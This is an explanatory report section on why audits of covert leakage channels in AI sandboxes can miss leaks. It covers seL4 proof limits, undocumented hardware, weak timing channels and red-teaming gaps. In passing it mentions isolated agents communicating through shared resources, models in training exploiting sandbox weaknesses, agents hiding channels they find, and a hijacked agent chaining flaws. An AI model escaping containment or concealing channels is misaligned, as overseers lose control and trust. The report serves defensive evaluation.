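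Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get round these devices until governments and researchers have developed and tested them, and recommend adding whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the undeclared work and how loyal those people are.

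## What can an audit fail to show?

An auditor can miss leakage channels even if the operator cooperates fully and everyone works carefully. Some of the limits are mathematical, and others come from secret hardware designs, short tests, and systems that change after the audit.

### No procedure works for every program

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether its output depends on a secret. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then outputs the secret. If P eventually stops, Q leaks the secret. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything, so it satisfies noninterference. A procedure that could tell whether Q leaks could therefore tell whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

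People can still prove that particular programs are safe. But an automatic tool that takes any program as input must sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed leaks, as He and Gligor did when they assumed that two branches always take different times.

A real computer has finite memory, so a tool could in principle check every state, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) shows that checking for leaks is hard even for simple programs whose variables are all true or false. One of its examples outputs "true" only if a logical formula and a secret are both true. The program leaks if any setting of the formula's variables makes it true, but 300 variables have about 10⁹⁰ settings, and no known method is fast for every formula.

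The difficulty also depends on the policy. Suppose A may send information to C only through F, a filter that removes secrets from logs. *Noninterference with Local Policies* (2012) finds that checking a system under this kind of policy is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, although the check stays manageable with few parties. The check would be easy if permission to send information through F implied permission to send it directly. For another definition of security under such policies, *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) proves that no general procedure can check every system, even with four parties.

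### How far the seL4 proofs reach

An operator can avoid the general problem by using a small system designed to be formally verified. The best example is the seL4 kernel, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). The first proof that its code matched its specification took 11 person-years. Later proofs showed that it can enforce confidentiality, and in 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced that the confidentiality proof was complete for 64-bit Arm processors.

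The table combines Heiser's account with the limits listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

| Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Storage channels through state the kernel knows about | Proven absent, under stated assumptions |
| Errors introduced by the compiler | Ruled out by checking the machine code against the C code |
| Timing channels | Not covered, work in progress |
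| Several processor cores | Not covered, work in progress |
| Real-time version | Proof expected in 2027 |
| Hardware that limits which memory a device can reach | Not covered |
| Startup, debugging and profiling | Not covered |
| Processor behaves as its specification says | Assumed |

The gap concerning devices matters on an AI server, because accelerators commonly read and write the host's memory directly.

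*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* proves that no information passes through the caches and similar state covered by its model if the kernel and hardware meet a list of requirements. In 2023, the researchers had not yet proved that seL4's code met those requirements. They also assumed a single core without simultaneous multithreading, and projects that are not allowed to communicate at all.

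Carrying such a proof from a design to its code is difficult. Suppose a random-number function is specified only to return an integer. Code that returns a secret integer meets the specification but leaks the secret. The storage proofs avoid this problem by specifying all observable behaviour exactly. Timing can't be specified exactly, because the specification can't include the exact order in which a processor accesses memory. The researchers therefore list every address the kernel might access and prove their result for all possible orders.

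According to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as seL4. If its specification were also a thousand times longer, the same kind of proof would take 11 million person-years. Splitting the kernel into a thousand independent modules would reduce this to 11,000 person-years at best. AI tools may reduce the effort, as one speaker argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), but for now an operator can realistically prove only small components.

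### Undocumented hardware

A matrix or proof covers only the state that its author includes, and processor makers leave much of a processor's state undocumented. This led to an error in the seL4 researchers' own defence. Ge and colleagues had loaded the kernel's shared data into the cache at every switch between projects, to put the cache in a known state. A later seL4 team tried to prove that this worked and found that it didn't. A cache discards old data by rules that manufacturers generally don't publish, so ordinary reads and writes can't reliably put it in a known state. The later team now thinks it can reduce the shared data until the problem disappears.

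A processor's usual specification, its instruction set, describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, warns that a manufacturer can therefore add an optimisation that leaks secrets without violating this specification. For example, a new chip might multiply by zero faster than by other numbers.

The leakage contracts mentioned earlier would add the missing promise. Let *c(s)* be the information that the contract allows a program to reveal when it starts in state *s*, and let *o(s)* be what an attacker observes on the real processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states *s* and *s′* with the same hidden hardware state,

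*c(s) = c(s′)* implies *o(s) = o(s′)*.

In Reineke's example, a division takes 32 clock cycles, or only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. This processor satisfies a contract under which division may reveal the divisor. It violates one under which division may reveal only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 takes one cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32, when that contract requires them to look the same. Under the first contract, a programmer knows never to divide by a secret. If the program reveals no secrets under the contract and the processor satisfies it, the attacker in the model learns nothing about those secrets.

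Manufacturers have started to offer narrower guarantees. Arm and Intel have modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V, an open instruction set, has a similar extension. But these guarantees don't rule out timing differences from speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions early on a guess. Researchers also still don't know how to express the guarantees exactly as leakage contracts.

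Researchers have proved that several simple open-source processors satisfy leakage contracts. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) derives a contract from the processor's design, then proves that it covers every leak in the paper's model. Commercial processors are too complex for these methods, and outsiders can only test them because they can't see the designs. Such tests have revealed previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Even a proved contract depends on its assumptions, and *Granite* (2026) notes that some real processors violate common ones.

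Time protection requires hardware that can reset its hidden state. Researchers added an instruction for this to an open-source RISC-V processor. It increased the chip's area by 0.4% and closed every timing channel they knew of on that processor. An auditor of a commercial server can't assume that its processor has such an instruction, and would also need to know whether its accelerators can reset their hidden state.

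### Channels too weak to detect

Suppose B normally sees a slow reply half the time, and A can raise the chance to 50.1% or lower it to 49.9%. A tester who runs each case 500,000 times should expect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect the channel only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection would take about two million runs in total. With 10,000 runs in total, the chance of an alarm is about 5.5%, compared with 5% if there were no channel.

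The capacity of this channel is

*C = 1 − H(0.501) ≈ 2 × 0.001² / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶* bits a use.

A channel that carries only about 3 millionths of a bit per use can still carry about 3 bits a second if the sender can use it a million times a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key could leak in about 90 seconds.

If A can shift the probability by a small amount δ in either direction, the tester needs about 1/δ² runs for an even chance of detecting the channel. Each run carries about 2δ²/ln 2 bits, so this kind of channel could carry about 2.9 bits in that many runs, whatever the value of δ. In the example, a tester who can run the channel at full speed has an even chance of detecting it after one second.

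Testers often can't run trials nearly as fast as the channel can carry signals. If each trial takes a tenth of a second because the tester has to restart both sandboxes, a million trials take about 28 hours. A test can also miss a leak by measuring the wrong thing. For example, a tester who only times each reply might miss information carried by the order in which two replies arrive.

The best way to address this limit is to test the channel at full speed where possible and report the smallest leak the test could have detected. In one experiment on seL4, a channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per observation when two projects shared a kernel. After each project got its own kernel, the estimate from 100,000 samples fell to 0.1 thousandths, which was also the limit set by sampling error. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* calls this channel closed. A leak of that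 size would carry 0.01 bits a second at 100 observations a second, and 100 bits a second at a million. An audit report should therefore state the smallest detectable leak in bits per second, along with the assumed number of observations per second.

### Safe parts, leaky whole

Suppose one component writes a random bit to a log, and another compares that bit with a secret bit and reports 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each output on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. An auditor who examined either output alone would correctly find no leak, but anyone who sees both can work out the secret.

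Security flaws can combine in a similar way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time. This was a break-in rather than a leakage channel, but a tester who judged each flaw separately would have underestimated the risk.

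Adding a permitted connection can also create a forbidden one. Suppose A is allowed to send notices to B, but B isn't allowed to send anything to A. The seL4 kernel delivers a notice by writing to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on B's state, so A can learn about B from the delay. Even if every delivery took the same time, the write would leave traces in the core's cache that A can detect. The timing proof for isolated projects doesn't cover this case.

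Slow channels also add up, so an environment can leak too fast even if each of its channels would be acceptable alone.

An operator can reduce these risks by setting one leakage limit for the whole environment and giving each channel a share of it. The tester should also run the assembled system with different secrets and compare all the outputs an observer could see, including combinations of them. Checking combinations catches the leak in the two-component example, but their number grows quickly with the number of outputs, so weak signals become harder to find.

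### Changes after the audit

Software updates, new processors and different scheduling settings can all make an audit out of date. If an operator changes a system every week and each change has a 1% chance of opening a channel, the chance of at least one new channel within a year is about 41%.

Missing hardware documentation can have the same effect. Time protection, for example, needs reliable figures for the longest time that operations can take. Researchers had worked out these figures for seL4 on an older generation of Arm processors, but Heiser reports that the analysis became outdated because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. The researchers have since repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

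When software changes, a proof checker identifies which steps of a machine-checked proof no longer hold. When the seL4 researchers added a record of memory accesses to the kernel's specification, they had to repair proofs that relied on hundreds of smaller results. An auditor gets no such warning from a matrix or a table of measured rates, or from a proof about software if the operator only changes the scheduler so that two projects start sharing a core.

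The audit report should list the changes that would invalidate each finding. The operator can rerun the timing tests automatically before each release, and withdraw approval when the processor, its firmware, the serving software or the placement of workloads changes. Rerunning the tests doesn't replace searching for new channels, because the tests cover only channels that were already known.

### When a red team finds nothing

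If a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) finds no channel, that shows only that the team couldn't find one with its skills, time and information. In tests that OpenAI published in October 2026, supposedly isolated agents communicated through four shared resources, but the tests don't rule out others.

Even if the environment stays the same, a stronger model may later find a channel that earlier ones missed. This is a problem for training because the model in the sandbox may become more capable than the models that tested it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed testing sandboxes repeatedly with checkpoints (saved versions of the model from the same training run) after a safety analysis. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company also recommended testing every service the model could access, including stored copies of the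 web.

By November, OpenAI said it was continuously testing its containment with teams of its strongest models. It also monitors the models, because the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing alone was not enough. Continuous testing makes the operator more likely to find a weakness before a model in training exploits it, but can't guarantee this.

Agents from the same company may also share blind spots, and an agent could find a channel without reporting it. Other teams should therefore repeat the search with different models and with people who know the hardware well. The operator can also plant known channels to see how many the red team reports. If it reports all of 20 planted channels, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of channels like them, assuming the 20 are a random sample of that kind. The test gives little evidence about kinds of channels that nobody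 thought to plant.

### When only the operator publishes the findings

Outsiders can check some of an operator's claims without access to its data centre. They can read the fixes it contributes to open-source software, or reproduce a cache channel on their own machines with the same type of microVM. They can also test a public service with two accounts, as Gu and colleagues did. But they can't see how the operator configured its hosts, whether its monitors missed an attempt, or whether it ran other tests and left out the bad results.

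An operator could make selective reporting harder by registering its tests with an outside body before running them. OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. An investigator could then trust that the transcripts hadn't changed, but would still need access to them and some evidence that none were missing.

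seL4 allows much stronger checks, because its code and proofs are public and anyone can run the proof checker. AI companies have a good reason to publish less, since a list of open channels would help attackers. They can instead give an outside team the full findings and access to a copy of the environment, and let the team publish its own conclusions. The US government team that tested ChatGPT Agent got early access, which helped it understand the system's design before it tested the released version. If the operator chooses which systems the outside team may examine, the team's conclusions apply only to those systems.
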